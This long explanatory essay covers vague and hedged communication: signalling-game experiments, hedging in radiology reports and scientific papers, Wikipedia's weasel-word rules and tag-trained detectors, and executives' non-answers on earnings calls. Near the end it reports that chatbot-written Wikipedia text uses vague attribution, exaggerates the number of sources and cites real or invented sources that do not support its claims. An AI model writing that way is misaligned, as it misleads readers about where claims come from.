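The proof assumes that readers are either fully trusting or fully sceptical, so Deversi and colleagues tested it on 158 people in Munich. Each person played 15 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a randomly chosen partner each time. In every round, the sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and either sent a message or stayed silent, and the receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. In the flexible treatment, the message could be any range that contained the number, while in the precise treatment it had to be the exact number. After each round, both players learned the true number and the guess.

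Senders soon learned to use ranges. Those with a 3 or a 4 most often sent the range from their number up to 5. Those with a 2 at first stayed silent, then switched to "2 to 5". Those with a 1 stayed silent more often than they sent "1 to 5". Senders in the flexible treatment disclosed something (a range or an exact number) 75 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent in the precise treatment, where they had to be exact. In the precise treatment, senders almost never disclosed a 0 or a 1, and they disclosed a 2 only 40 per cent of the time.

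Every receiver understood an exact number. When receivers in the flexible treatment saw a range or got no message, their guesses clustered at the bottom and the middle of the range, as the model assumes. On a scale from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the top, the average guess was 0.25, while the true numbers averaged 0.13. Deversi and colleagues classed receivers as naive if they chose the exact middle in at least 15 per cent of the rounds where they didn't see an exact number. By this rather broad definition, 43 per cent were naive.

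Forcing senders to be precise made naive receivers more accurate by about a quarter of a point. Sophisticated receivers became slightly less accurate, but that difference could be chance. For all receivers together, accuracy improved by only 0.06 of a point, which could also be chance. When Deversi and colleagues kept only the 70 per cent of rounds in which senders behaved as the theory predicts, a restriction they chose after seeing the data, the improvement rose to 0.16 and became statistically significant. They defend the restriction by arguing that professional marketers and lawyers rarely make students' mistakes, such as staying silent with a 5. That is plausible, but the experiment still supports precision rules much better as protection for trusting readers than as a benefit to readers in general.

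Receivers also became more sceptical with practice. In the flexible treatment, their average guess fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, which was still too high. Readers of advertisements or press releases seldom get this practice, because nobody tells them the true figure afterwards.

Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main tester of consumer products, already requires precision. It gives each product an exact mark and a verbal grade, and doesn't let companies advertise the grade without the mark. Such a rule suits cases where the speaker knows the exact figure, as the senders in Munich always did, but an organisation may give a range because that is all it knows. Deversi and colleagues concede that forcing it to give a single figure would then leave readers too sure of that figure.

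### When the speaker can lie freely

The software in Munich didn't allow false messages. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked what happens when a speaker can say anything, and the listener has only the speaker's word for it. They found that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's will in effect report only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in one of the proofs but confirmed the theorem.)

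For example, a builder knows how many days a job will take, and every length from 0 to 100 days is equally likely. The client wants to allow exactly the time needed, while the builder wants ten days more. If the client believed exact figures, a builder who needed 30 days would say 40. The client would soon learn to discount such figures, and they would become useless.

But the client can believe a coarser report. Suppose the builder says "short" for any job under 30 days and "long" for anything over. The client allows 15 days for a short job and 65 for a long one, the middle of each range. A builder who needs 30 days wants the client to allow 40, which is 25 days from either allowance, so he has no reason to prefer one word to the other. A builder with a shorter job prefers to say "short", and one with a longer job prefers "long". If the builder wanted only two extra days, he could credibly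 use as many as five categories. If he wanted 25 or more, the client could believe nothing he said.

In this example, the builder gains no extra time on average by being vague. The client allows an average of 50 days, which is also the average length of a job, and both of them put up with allowances that are often badly wrong. An imprecise statement is therefore not always a successful trick. The speaker may be imprecise because nobody would believe anything more exact.

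Even so, some builders could be more helpful. If a builder who needs 35 days says "long", the client allows 65. If the builder said "short", the client would allow 15, which is closer to 35. Blume and Board (2008), in *Intentional Vagueness*, point out that Crawford and Sobel's model also has such speakers, and call them intentionally vague.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows how the speaker's interests differ from her own and discounts what he says accordingly. A client who has never hired a builder can't do this. The 43 per cent of naive receivers in Munich knew exactly what the senders wanted and still didn't allow for it properly. The model also assumes that speakers lie whenever it benefits them, which real people often don't do.

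### Keeping a clear conscience and a good name

In *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023) measured how much people will give up to avoid lying. They asked 231 students to look at a random number from 1 to 10 and report it, and paid them half the reported number in dollars. Each student did this twice, with a new number each time. In one task, students had to report a single number. In the other, they could report several, and the computer picked one of them at random to set the payment.

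A student who saw a 3 could earn $1.50 by reporting it or $5 by claiming a 10. In the second task, she could also report "3, 8, 9 or 10", which includes the true number and pays $3.75 on average.

For 97 of the students, who took part anonymously, the experimenters could see the number drawn and so could count lies. Of these, 43 per cent lied when they had to report a single number, but only 31 per cent lied when they could be vague. Sixteen students lied in the first case and told the truth in the second, and they gave up about 58 cents on average to avoid lying.

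In some sessions, students kept their cameras on, and the experimenter knew who had sent each report but not which number the student had seen. The fairest comparison is with 55 anonymous students whose numbers were also hidden from the experimenter.

| | Honesty on view | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Average report, one number only | 7.00 | 8.16 |
| Average report, several numbers allowed | 8.28 | 8.49 |
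| Share of students who were vague | 75% | 51% |

When students had to report a single number, those who were being observed reported much lower numbers than those who weren't. When they could report several, the difference almost disappeared, and what remained could be due to chance. Vagueness apparently let the observed students look honest without giving up much money.

Students who were visible to an audience also took more care over how their vagueness looked. Only 36 per cent of their vague reports took an obvious form, such as a low number plus one or more of the highest, compared with 61 per cent among the anonymous students. About half of the visible students' vague reports were unbroken ranges, such as 6 to 10. Sun and Papadokonstantaki suggest that students feared the audience would take obvious vagueness for a lie. A range looks more like ordinary uncertainty, although everyone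 here knew that the student had seen a single number.

Some caution is needed because students chose their own time slots and the experimenters ran the anonymous sessions with hidden numbers later than the others. The experimenter never saw the numbers of the students on view, so nobody can say how many of them lied. In Sun and Papadokonstantaki's model, the audience rationally judges how likely each kind of report is to be honest, but the experiment didn't test what any audience believed. Money also doesn't fully explain the students' choices. Of the 67 students who told the truth when vagueness was allowed and their numbers were visible, 16 gave an exact number below 10, although a vague report would have paid them more.

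Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011), in *Hiding an inconvenient truth*, studied vagueness in a game where two players, a leader and a follower, each chose whether to contribute to a joint project. Only the leader knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. If it was low, neither player should contribute, and if it was high, both should. If it was intermediate, both players did better when both contributed than when neither did, but each did best if only the other contributed. The leader chose first, and the follower saw her choice and a message from her about the value.

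A leader who admits that the value is intermediate gives the follower a reason to keep his money. When the value was intermediate, leaders who had to name one value often lied and said "high". The 2010 version of the paper reports that leaders who could be vague lied much less in this situation, and often said "intermediate or high" or sent a blank message.

A careful follower would have worked out that "intermediate or high" meant intermediate, because leaders with a high value usually said so plainly. But followers didn't seem to notice, and they kept contributing when the leader did. As a result, the two players together did as well as in a version of the game without messages. A follower who had seen through the vague message could have earned more in that round, but over many rounds, followers can do better this way than if leaders always told the exact truth.

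### When vagueness helps the listener

That outcome depended on followers missing something. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) reports the economist Barton Lipman's view that when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, vagueness has value only if people's rationality is limited. Economists who defend vagueness therefore often start from a conflict of interest.

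Blume and Board consider a language in which listeners catch only roughly what a speaker means, as the State Department official did with Kent's "serious possibility". To see how this can help, suppose a coming storm has a three in four chance of being severe, and a forecaster knows whether it will be severe or mild. People prepare on a scale from 0 to 1, matching the probability they give to a severe storm, and the forecaster wants them to do 0.6 more than they would if they knew the truth. If words were perfectly clear, she would call even a mild storm severe, because the 0.6 she wants is closer to 1 than to 0. People would learn to ignore her and prepare at 0.75 every time.

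If people can't be sure exactly what she meant, she can describe a mild storm in slightly milder terms than a severe one. Some listeners will notice the difference and others won't, so average preparation for a mild storm falls below 0.75, towards the 0.6 she wants. This gives her a reason to describe the two storms differently, and her listeners learn something. She is still being intentionally vague, since she could have used words that more clearly meant "mild".

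In this two-storm model, the forecaster generally becomes vaguer as her interests move further from the public's. Blume and Board prove this for stable outcomes, which people would return to after a small disturbance, and acknowledge exceptions elsewhere. They also show that with four possible states instead of two, a blurred language can do harm by preventing a speaker from distinguishing them all, even when she and the listener want the same thing.

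Their listener knows the odds, the forecaster's bias and how blurred the language is, and calculates correctly from all three. Kellner and colleagues tested how real people respond to related messages, which use symbols with uncertain meanings. A computer drew a number from 0 to 100 and showed the participant one of three symbols. One symbol meant the number was below 50. The other two stood for the lower and upper parts of the range from 50 to 100, but a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of colours determined which was which. Participants then guessed the number.

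The uncertain symbols shifted people's guesses in the direction that theory predicts, partly because people who disliked unknown odds chose guesses that protected them against either meaning. But the participants had shown that they were good at updating their beliefs on new evidence, so the result doesn't easily justify being vague with a general audience.

Erev, Wallsten and Neal (1991), in *Vagueness, Ambiguity, and the Cost of Mutual Understanding*, argue that vagueness can help a group that does best when its members act differently from one another, because people are more likely to do so if they understand the same message in different ways. For example, if a radio station announces a twenty-minute delay on a bridge, nearly every driver may switch to the tunnel and block it. If it describes traffic on the bridge as "fairly heavy", some will switch and others will stay. In their experiment,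 people used vague messages more often when vagueness benefited the group.

This only works if readers disagree in roughly the right proportions, which the speaker can't control. The group must also need a mixture of responses. If everyone on a street has to leave before a flood, a warning of "fairly heavy" rain will lead some of them to stay home.

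## Why do careful writers overhedge, and what does it cost their readers?

Most of the vague speakers in these games had something to gain by it, but writers also overhedge without meaning to mislead anyone, and their readers still lose information. For example, hedging has been a problem for more than a century in the reports radiologists write to interpret scans for the doctors treating the patient, according to McCoubrie (2026) in *The rules of actionable reporting*. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, writes that almost all radiologists sometimes avoid committing themselves, and lists "no evidence of" and "no obvious" among the phrases that make a report less certain and often less useful.

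### What "cannot be excluded" tells a doctor

Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, examined 983 CT reports on adults with suspected appendicitis at a large teaching hospital. They classed 152 (15.5 per cent) as indeterminate because the conclusion used wording such as "cannot be excluded", "equivocal" or "possible". Two other radiologists reread those 152 reports without looking at the scans and judged that in 33 of them the original radiologist had meant that the chance of appendicitis was below 10 per cent. Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. So in about a fifth of the hedged reports, the radiologist seems to have been surer than the conclusion suggested.

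Most of the other hedges look justified. Of the 119 patients whose reports remained indeterminate, 53 had appendicitis, which is close to an even chance.

Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest that loose wording may have led to needless surgery, because surgeons operated on 61.3 per cent of patients with indeterminate reports and only 3.1 per cent of those with negative ones. But both figures use the groups as they stood after the rereading, which had moved the 33 badly worded reports to the negative group. The figures therefore compare patients whose scans really were unclear with patients whose scans were clear, and surgeons would treat those groups differently however well the radiologists wrote.

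*Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Rosenkrantz of how people react to different descriptions of a harmless-looking finding. The hedged phrase "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" carried a 75 per cent likelihood of another scan, compared with 2 per cent for "benign cyst". The extra scan is worthwhile if the radiologist had a real doubt, but if she was sure it was a cyst and added "tumor not excluded" from habit, the patient goes through an unnecessary scan and some anxious weeks.

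Readers don't take such phrases to mean that cancer is likely. In *Interpretive differences between patients and radiologists*, Mityul, Gilcrease-Garcia and colleagues (2018) asked patients and radiologists to put a likelihood on common phrases, and both groups gave "cannot exclude cancer" the lowest. But even a small chance of cancer can justify a scan. The two groups disagreed about most of the other phrases. Patients found "probably metastatic disease" (cancer that has spread) the most alarming, while radiologists ranked it sixth.

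Doctors disagree too. For *Communication in radiology* (2022), Silva, Mendes and colleagues asked 56 radiologists and 50 other doctors at a Brazilian cancer centre to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). The two groups' averages were close, with "probably" at 7.75 for the radiologists and 8.03 for the others. But agreement between individuals was poor, at 0.10 to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Radiologists' rankings of "indeterminate" ranged from 1 to 10. They also placed "suspicious" well above "possible", while the other doctors placed it slightly below. Individual disagreement matters more to a patient than the group averages, because treatment depends on how one doctor reads one radiologist's report.

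### Lawsuits, habit and missing information

The obvious explanation for this hedging is fear of being sued. AuntMinnie's *Most malpractice suits resolved in radiologists' favor* reports a survey in which about half of radiologists said the threat of a malpractice claim always or almost always influenced them. That fear encourages hedging because a patient is much more likely to sue over a missed tumour than over an unnecessary scan. *Defensive Dictation in Radiology*, a radiologist's 2012 column in Diagnostic Imaging, admits that vague wording may protect the radiologist who writes it by making him harder to pin down, though it is less helpful to the doctor who reads it.

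Hedging may not even protect the radiologist. McCoubrie says there is evidence that defensive hedging doesn't prevent liability, and cites Mezrich (2019), *Hiding in the Hedges*, an overview of malpractice claims and how to avoid them. A comparison of how hedged and plain reports fare in court would be stronger evidence. McCoubrie also notes that most lawsuits over poor communication arise because the radiologist didn't stress that a finding was urgent or unexpected. Hedges make such a finding easier to overlook.

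The survey shows that radiologists worry about lawsuits, but not that the worry makes them hedge. Some hedging is habit. According to the Applied Radiology editorial *Let's trim those overgrown hedges*, many trainees memorise stock hedging phrases and use them constantly. The doctor who orders the scan can also be at fault. McCoubrie points out that requests often arrive with too little medical history or no clear question, and that radiologists who know more about the patient can hedge less. A radiologist who is told only "abdominal pain" has more possibilities to cover, and her hedges may accurately describe what she knows.

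### What scales and training changed

Like Kent, some radiologists tried giving the words fixed meanings. In *How sure are you, doctor?*, Panicek and Hricak describe a short vocabulary they developed in 2009, which their hospital prints in every report. Slides from the American College of Radiology (ACR) give the values: "consistent with" means more than 90 per cent, "probable" about 75 and "possible" about 50.

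Radiologists seem to know enough to use such a scale. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* describes studies of appendicitis and prostate cancer in which the certainty radiologists reported strongly matched what laboratory examination later found. Getting them to use one is harder, and voluntary schemes have had only modest to moderate success.

For some findings, radiologists can give the reader an actual risk. A review, *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, takes the example of a simple 4 cm ovarian cyst in a woman past the menopause. The radiologist can assign the cyst to a standard category instead of adding that "cancer cannot be excluded". Both allow for the possibility of cancer, but the category also tells the reader that the cyst is almost certainly benign, with a risk of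 important cancer below 0.5 per cent.

But rigid rules can also create uncertainty. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues also tried a formula that classified each appendicitis case by the width of the appendix and three other signs. It put 27.9 or 46.1 per cent of cases in its middle categories, "possible" and "probable", depending on the width threshold, while the radiologists had been unsure about far fewer.

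Zafar and colleagues tried training instead. They counted phrases expressing a degree of certainty, from "consistent with" to "unlikely", in scan reports at a hospital in Karachi. They found 82 in 40 reports before teaching, 47 in 50 after one session, and 57 in 50 after a second. They call this fall, from about two per report to about one, an improvement in diagnostic confidence. But the samples were small, the patients differed, and nobody checked whether the diagnoses were right. The count would also fall if radiologists made their reports worse by deleting a "possibly" they had good reason to write.

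### Are researchers hedging less?

The same difficulty affects studies of scientific writing. In *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, Yao, Wei and Wang (2023) searched for about 50 hedging terms, such as "could" and "appear to", in more than 2,600 research articles published in *Science* from 1997 to 2021. The rate fell by about 40 per cent, from 115.8 to 67.42 per 10,000 words. *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*, a post on the blog Behind the Black, quotes these figures and blames politics for the drop.

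The decline in hedging may have more ordinary explanations. Vinson, an editor at *Science* quoted in OncoDaily (2024), points out that the study covered only Research Articles, a format the journal once reserved for a few landmark papers and later used for many more. Those landmark papers may have been especially likely to hedge. She also thinks that editors have moved away from an older style that encouraged hedging and the passive voice. Editors also add hedges when the language sounds more definite than the evidence. The study counted hedges only in the published text, so it can't show what authors first wrote or what reviewers and editors made them change.

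The trend extends beyond *Science*. Bas's *Scientific writing in health and medicine is more direct and attention-grabbing* reports a study of nearly 21 million abstracts from 1950 to 2021, which found that medical writing had become more direct.

*Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic problem: hedging words are unreliable signs of uncertainty. "We could not open the valve" contains "could" but expresses no doubt, while "Our sample was too small to tell" expresses a great deal of doubt without any of the usual hedges. Scientists may therefore be admitting as much uncertainty as before, but in different words. Even if they are admitting less, the figures can't show whether the hedges that disappeared were useful, because that depends on which claims they were attached to.

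### Ten sentences, two doubts

Suppose a surveyor inspects a house and writes ten sentences for the buyer:

1. The roof is sound.
2. The gutters are clear.
3. The chimney is probably stable.
4. The windows are in good order.
5. The loft is dry.
6. The boiler is safe.
7. The drains are clear.
8. The bathroom floor is probably solid.
9. The wiring is modern.
10. The garage is watertight.

She is 99 per cent sure of eight of these and 70 per cent sure of the two that say "probably". A buyer who can afford two specialist inspections will have someone look at the chimney and the bathroom floor.

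Now suppose the surveyor is nervous and writes "appears to be" in all ten sentences. None of them is false, and each might pass for ordinary caution, but the buyer no longer knows where to send the specialists. If she picks two of the ten items at random, she has a 1 in 45 chance of choosing both doubtful ones and a 62 per cent chance of missing both. To be sure of checking both, she has to pay for ten inspections instead of two.

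She would do little better if she knew how reliable the surveyor's "appears to be" was on average. The average is 93 per cent, so she would assume a 7 per cent risk for every item. That is seven times the true risk for the roof and less than a quarter of the true risk for the chimney.

The surveyor could use "appears to be" for the eight safe items and a weaker phrase for the other two, and the buyer could still tell them apart. The harm comes from using the same hedge everywhere. KevinMD's *‘Normal’ is one of the most powerful words a radiologist can use* (2016) describes how radiologists, when a CT scan of the neck shows no fracture, remind the doctor that CT "does not exclude ligamentous injury". This is true, and useful to a doctor who didn't know it, but the essay says the lesson is lost by the second reading. A doctor who sees the same warning on every normal scan can't tell when a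 radiologist has a particular reason to suspect a torn ligament.

### Do hedges make readers trust a writer less?

A writer might hedge every claim because hedging only the doubtful ones feels like confessing to a weakness. Experiments suggest that admitting specific doubts hurts a writer's credibility less than writers fear. In *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research*, Jensen (2008) had 601 people read news reports of cancer studies, with or without the studies' limitations. Readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the report included the limitations, and more when the doubts came from the scientists who had done the research than when they came from outsiders.

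In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Readers noticed when a figure came with a statement of uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

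One study found a gain in trust and the other a slight loss, perhaps because admitting a study's limitations is different from giving a margin around a statistic. Both, however, tested specific doubts. The results should reassure a surveyor who hedges two sentences out of ten, but they are little evidence of how readers would react if all ten were hedged.

Readers can also trust a writer without acting on what she writes. McCoubrie cites evidence that doctors are more likely to follow a radiologist's recommendation when it is unconditional. A radiologist who is sure that a patient needs a biopsy should therefore not write that one "may be considered".

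### What happens when others repeat the claim

Even a well-placed hedge may be lost, either when scientists paraphrase it, as Chen and colleagues noted, or when the finding is reported to the public. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers they announced. A third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did, for example by turning "coffee drinkers had fewer strokes" into "coffee prevents strokes". When the press release exaggerated in this way, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it didn't. The press releases may not have caused all of that difference, because some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate.

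Readers who get only bare claims are in much the same position as readers who get only hedged ones. If the surveyor had left out both of her "probablys", the buyer would again have had ten sentences that all looked alike, and she would probably have inspected nothing. Overhedging may also make readers more likely to drop the hedges when they repeat what they read. If the surveyor hedges only where she has doubts, the buyer can easily tell her brother that the house is fine apart from the chimney and perhaps the bathroom floor. If all ten sentences say "appears to be", she will probably tell him that the house is fine.

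## How does Wikipedia define and tag weasel words?

Wikipedia's readers usually can't ask a writer what a vague phrase means, because volunteers write the articles together, often under pseudonyms, and anyone may later change a sentence. Readers have to judge a claim by the sources the article gives, and a phrase like "experts say" leaves them without one. Wikipedia's editors therefore have a written rule against such phrases and a set of tags for marking them.

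### The rule and its exceptions

Wikipedia's rule on weasel words is on a page about words to watch in its Manual of Style. In the June 2025 version, the rule appears under the heading "Unsupported attributions", and the phrases listed include "some people say", "many scholars state", "research has shown" and "is widely regarded as". Each phrase attributes a claim to someone without making clear who.

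Editors don't have to remove every phrase on the list. The page begins by stating that Wikipedia has no forbidden words, and it allows these phrases in several places:

- The lead, which is the summary at the top of an article, may use one if the article below supplies the attribution. "Historians widely regard the treaty as a failure" is fine if a later section names the historians.
- The first sentence of a paragraph may use one if the rest of the paragraph does the same job.
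- An editor may report that a reliable source used such a phrase, as long as the report is accurate. If a history of music says that most critics preferred the second symphony, the editor can credit that statement to the book.
- Quotations stay as they are.

Because of the first two exceptions, a sentence that breaks the rule in one article can be a fair summary in another, so the sentence alone isn't enough to judge by.

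The list doesn't include a plain "may" or "probably". But Wikipedia's policy against original research stops editors from interpreting evidence themselves. The reporter who thought there was a three in four chance that the Mill Road bus lane had worked could write "probably" in her newspaper, but a Wikipedia editor with the same timings and opinion could write it only if a published source had expressed that doubt.

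### What the tags ask for

An editor who notices a weasel phrase should ideally rewrite it. If she doesn't know how, she can type the name of a tag in double curly brackets after the phrase. Readers then see a short superscript note, and another editor may fix the sentence.

| What the reader sees | Typical place | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| [who?] | after a vague group, such as "some critics" | the critics' names |
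| [by whom?] | after a passive, such as "is considered" | the name of whoever considers it so |
| [according to whom?] | after an opinion in the form of a fact, such as "the finest bridge in Wales" | the name of the person who holds the opinion |
| [citation needed] | after a claim with no source | a published source that supports the claim |
| [weasel words] | after any weasel phrase | a rewritten sentence |

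There is also a banner for the top of an article that has weasel words throughout.

"Citation needed" is the best known of these tags, but it is a weak defence against weasel words because an editor can satisfy it without changing the sentence. Suppose an article states that "some critics disliked the film", and an editor adds a footnote to one bad review. The sentence now has a source, but it still refers to several critics when the footnote cites only one. A "who?" tag is harder to satisfy this way, since the editor would have to name the critic and would notice that there was only one.

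Editors have no deadline for acting on a weasel tag. In *Finding Hedges by Chasing Weasels*, Ganter and Strube (2009) describe the tags as short-lived because they expect someone to repair a marked phrase soon. They give no figures for how long tags lasted, but they point out that Wikipedia's edit history records every tag ever placed, so a researcher could measure it.

### Repairing a sentence

Suppose the town's Wikipedia article contains the evasive sentence "Many believe the new bus lane may have improved travel on Mill Road." An editor who has never visited the town adds a tag, and readers see "Many[who?] believe".

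A second editor could get rid of the tag by deleting "many believe" and "may", which would leave "The new bus lane has improved travel on Mill Road." This sentence has no weasel words, but it is worse than the original because it states as fact something that no source has shown.

Instead, she looks for a source and finds the council's published timings. She writes: "The town council reported that bus journeys on Mill Road were ten per cent shorter in the four weeks after the lane opened than in the four weeks before. It added that the school holidays may explain part of the difference." She adds a footnote citing the council's report and removes the tag.

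The new sentence replaces "many" with the council and "improved travel" with a ten per cent cut in journey times. It keeps "may", but the doubt is now the council's own and comes with a reason. To keep the claim about what people believe as well, the editor would need a source such as a survey, and could then write that 230 of 400 residents thought the buses were faster. If she found no source for any of it, she would have to remove the sentence.

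Wikipedia's Manual of Style makes a similar correction to a sentence about an imaginary politician. It replaces "Senator Smith often discusses foreign policy in his speeches" with a statement that he discussed it during his election campaign and in his victory speech at a named convention centre. Readers can look up both occasions, whereas the original would be true of almost any senator.

### Using the tags to train software

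Ganter and Strube saw that Wikipedia volunteers who tagged weasel words had unintentionally been labelling examples for software that detects hedges. Any single copy of Wikipedia would contain few tags, so they collected several copies from 2006 to 2008 and kept only the articles with a weasel tag. This gave them 168,923 different sentences but only 437 tags, or about one for every 390 sentences.

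Many of the tagged phrases fell into three classes:

- subjects that leave the number or identity vague, such as "some people", "experts" and "many";
- passives that leave out the source, such as "it is believed";
- adverbs such as "often" and "probably".

The last class includes many honest hedges, such as the "probably" in the calibrated sentence about Mill Road. Wikipedia's guidelines at the time were also broader than the 2025 list, and gave "I think" and "It may be that" as examples of weasel words.

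Vincze (2013), in *Weasels, Hedges and Peacocks*, labelled these categories separately in Wikipedia articles. In her scheme, a weasel leaves out something the reader needs, such as the source; a hedge blurs a quality or a quantity; and a peacock term is praise that nobody can verify. Wikipedia's editors also call words like "legendary" and "brilliant" peacock terms, and repair them in the same way as weasels. In their example, editors replace "the defining figure of the 1960s counterculture" with the fact that *Time* magazine put Bob Dylan on its list of the century's most important people.

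Ganter and Strube built two detectors. The simpler one looks at the five words before each tag. If a word *w* occurs *W* times in those positions and *C* times in the whole collection, its score is

*W* / log₂*C* + 1 / (its average distance from the tag).

A word that occurs 1,024 times, including 20 times near a tag at an average distance of two words, scores 20/10 + 1/2 = 2.5. The detector adds up the scores of all the words in a sentence, maps the total to a scale with a maximum of 1, and flags the sentence if the result passes a threshold. The second detector scores only the key words of phrases that fit one of the three classes.

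They tested both on 500 sentences from a 2009 copy of Wikipedia, half with tags and half without, and on 246 sentences that four people had labelled. The F-score in the table combines the two percentages above it, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Words near tags | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged sentences it caught | 98% | 68% |
| Flagged sentences that had a tag | 55% | 69% |
| F-score | 0.70 | 0.68 |
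| Hand-labelled weasels it caught | 100% | 78% |
| Flagged sentences that people had labelled as weasels | 42% | 61% |
| F-score | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The two detectors look equally good on the tagged sentences, but the F-score is misleading here. A program that flagged all 500 sentences would score 0.67. The simpler detector comes close to doing that, since its percentages imply that it flagged about 200 of the 250 untagged sentences, compared with about 76 for the other detector. The formula may be the cause, because dividing by a logarithm does little to lower the scores of common words. If "the" appeared 262,144 times and was near a tag 90 times by chance, it would score at least 5, twice the score of the word in the example above.

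The even split also makes the task much easier than real editing. In the 2009 copy, the articles with weasel tags had 328 tags in 70,437 sentences. At the same error rate, the better detector would have flagged more than 21,000 of those sentences, and only about one in a hundred of the flagged sentences would have had a tag.

### What the tags miss

Many of those flags would have been correct, though. When Ganter and Strube looked at the sentences their second detector ranked highest, they found many weasels that no editor had tagged, all in articles where at least one editor had already been looking for weasel words. So the lack of a tag often means only that nobody has checked the sentence, and anyone who trains software on untagged sentences as examples of clean writing will include some that contain weasel words. A competition at the 2010 CoNLL conference on computational language learning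 used Wikipedia paragraphs labelled by hand.

People who check sentences for weasel words don't always agree. The four people who labelled sentences for Ganter and Strube followed guidelines adapted from Wikipedia's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their overall agreement was 0.65, with individual pairs ranging from 0.45 to 0.80. Wikipedia's volunteers have had no common training and choose which articles to read, so their tags are probably less consistent than these labels.

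A sentence can pass all these tests and still mislead. Suppose the editor who repaired the Mill Road sentence had left out the remark about the school holidays. Her version would name the council and give an exact figure that readers could check in the council's report. No tag for weasel words would apply, but most readers would conclude that the lane had made the buses faster.

### Vague attribution in AI-written articles

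Since 2025, editors have also treated vague attribution as a possible sign that a chatbot wrote the text. The volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup keeps a list of such signs. The list was public by October 2025, when FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) drew attention to it. As of October 2026, Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing is still advice and not policy, and it refers editors to the Manual of Style for the general rule on attribution. It also warns that people write this way too, and chatbots learned it from them.

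The guide lists "experts argue", "observers have cited" and "industry reports", all of which editors would have tagged in 2009. It puts more emphasis than the older rule on exaggerating the number of sources. In July 2025, someone edited the article on BRICS, a group of countries that includes India and China, to say that a statement by the group's leaders "was widely interpreted as aimed at Islamabad". The footnote cited one Indian newspaper article. A December 2025 passage about a toy attributed a view to "publications such as" two named magazines, implying there were others, but cited only those two. To catch this, an editor has to count the sources and compare them with the wording.

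Vague statements of connection are among the most common signs in October 2026. The guide gives the made-up example "sources identified John Doe as being associated with leadership of ExampleCorp", where a person would write that he was its chief executive. A "who?" tag after "sources" would not help much here, because readers still wouldn't know what job Doe had even if an editor named every source.

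Some newer chatbots can search the web and often name a source, but the guide warns that the source may not have said anything like what the article claims. In August 2025, somebody added a sentence about a restaurant in Adelaide that credited coverage by ABC News, but the reference didn't exist. Invented references like this are easy to expose. Wiki Education, which trains new editors, examined suspected AI-written articles from its own courses and reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that only 7 per cent had fake sources, while more than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real sources for claims those sources didn't support. An editor can spot "experts say" from the article alone, but she has to open and read the source to find this kind of error.

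## How do companies use vague wording, and who holds them to it?

Unlike a Wikipedia editor, who can look up the source of a doubtful sentence, an investor often can't check a company's statement because only the company has the figures. She can question its executives, and she may be able to sue if they mislead her. Customers who read a misleading advertisement can complain to a regulator. Analysts, courts and regulators therefore all have to judge companies' hedges, and they do so in different ways.

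### Questions that executives don't answer

Most large American companies hold a quarterly conference call where executives present results and take questions, mainly from analysts who advise investors. *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) gives an example from Delta Air Lines. One of its finance chiefs said in January 2021 that the airline had banned more than 800 passengers for refusing to wear masks. When a journalist asked how many of them it had banned in the previous week, he replied, "A number. Not a huge number, but a number."

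In *Non-answers during conference calls*, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019) wrote software to count explicit non-answers, such as "we do not disclose those numbers" or "I don't know". Paid workers read 1,796 answers and marked the phrases that showed an executive wasn't answering. Research assistants settled the disagreements. Gow and colleagues wrote search patterns to fit 1,296 of these answers and tested them on the other 500.

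The software caught 79 per cent of the non-answers in the test, but only 59 per cent of the answers it flagged were non-answers. Its overall accuracy was 89.2 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 85.8 per cent, because the published percentages imply that only 71 of the 500 answers were non-answers. Because the software searches for phrases of refusal, it also misses executives who change the subject, and it would probably miss vague wording such as "a number". The head of Adobe, for example, kept talking about a different product when asked why the company's software cost more in Australia.

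With those limits, Gow and colleagues ran the software on about two million answers from 2002 to 2015. It flagged 11 per cent, or nearly four per call, and the rate hardly changed. Outright refusals were more than twice as common as claims not to know. Executives almost never offered to discuss a question after the call, probably because a US rule stops companies from telling favoured investors what others haven't heard.

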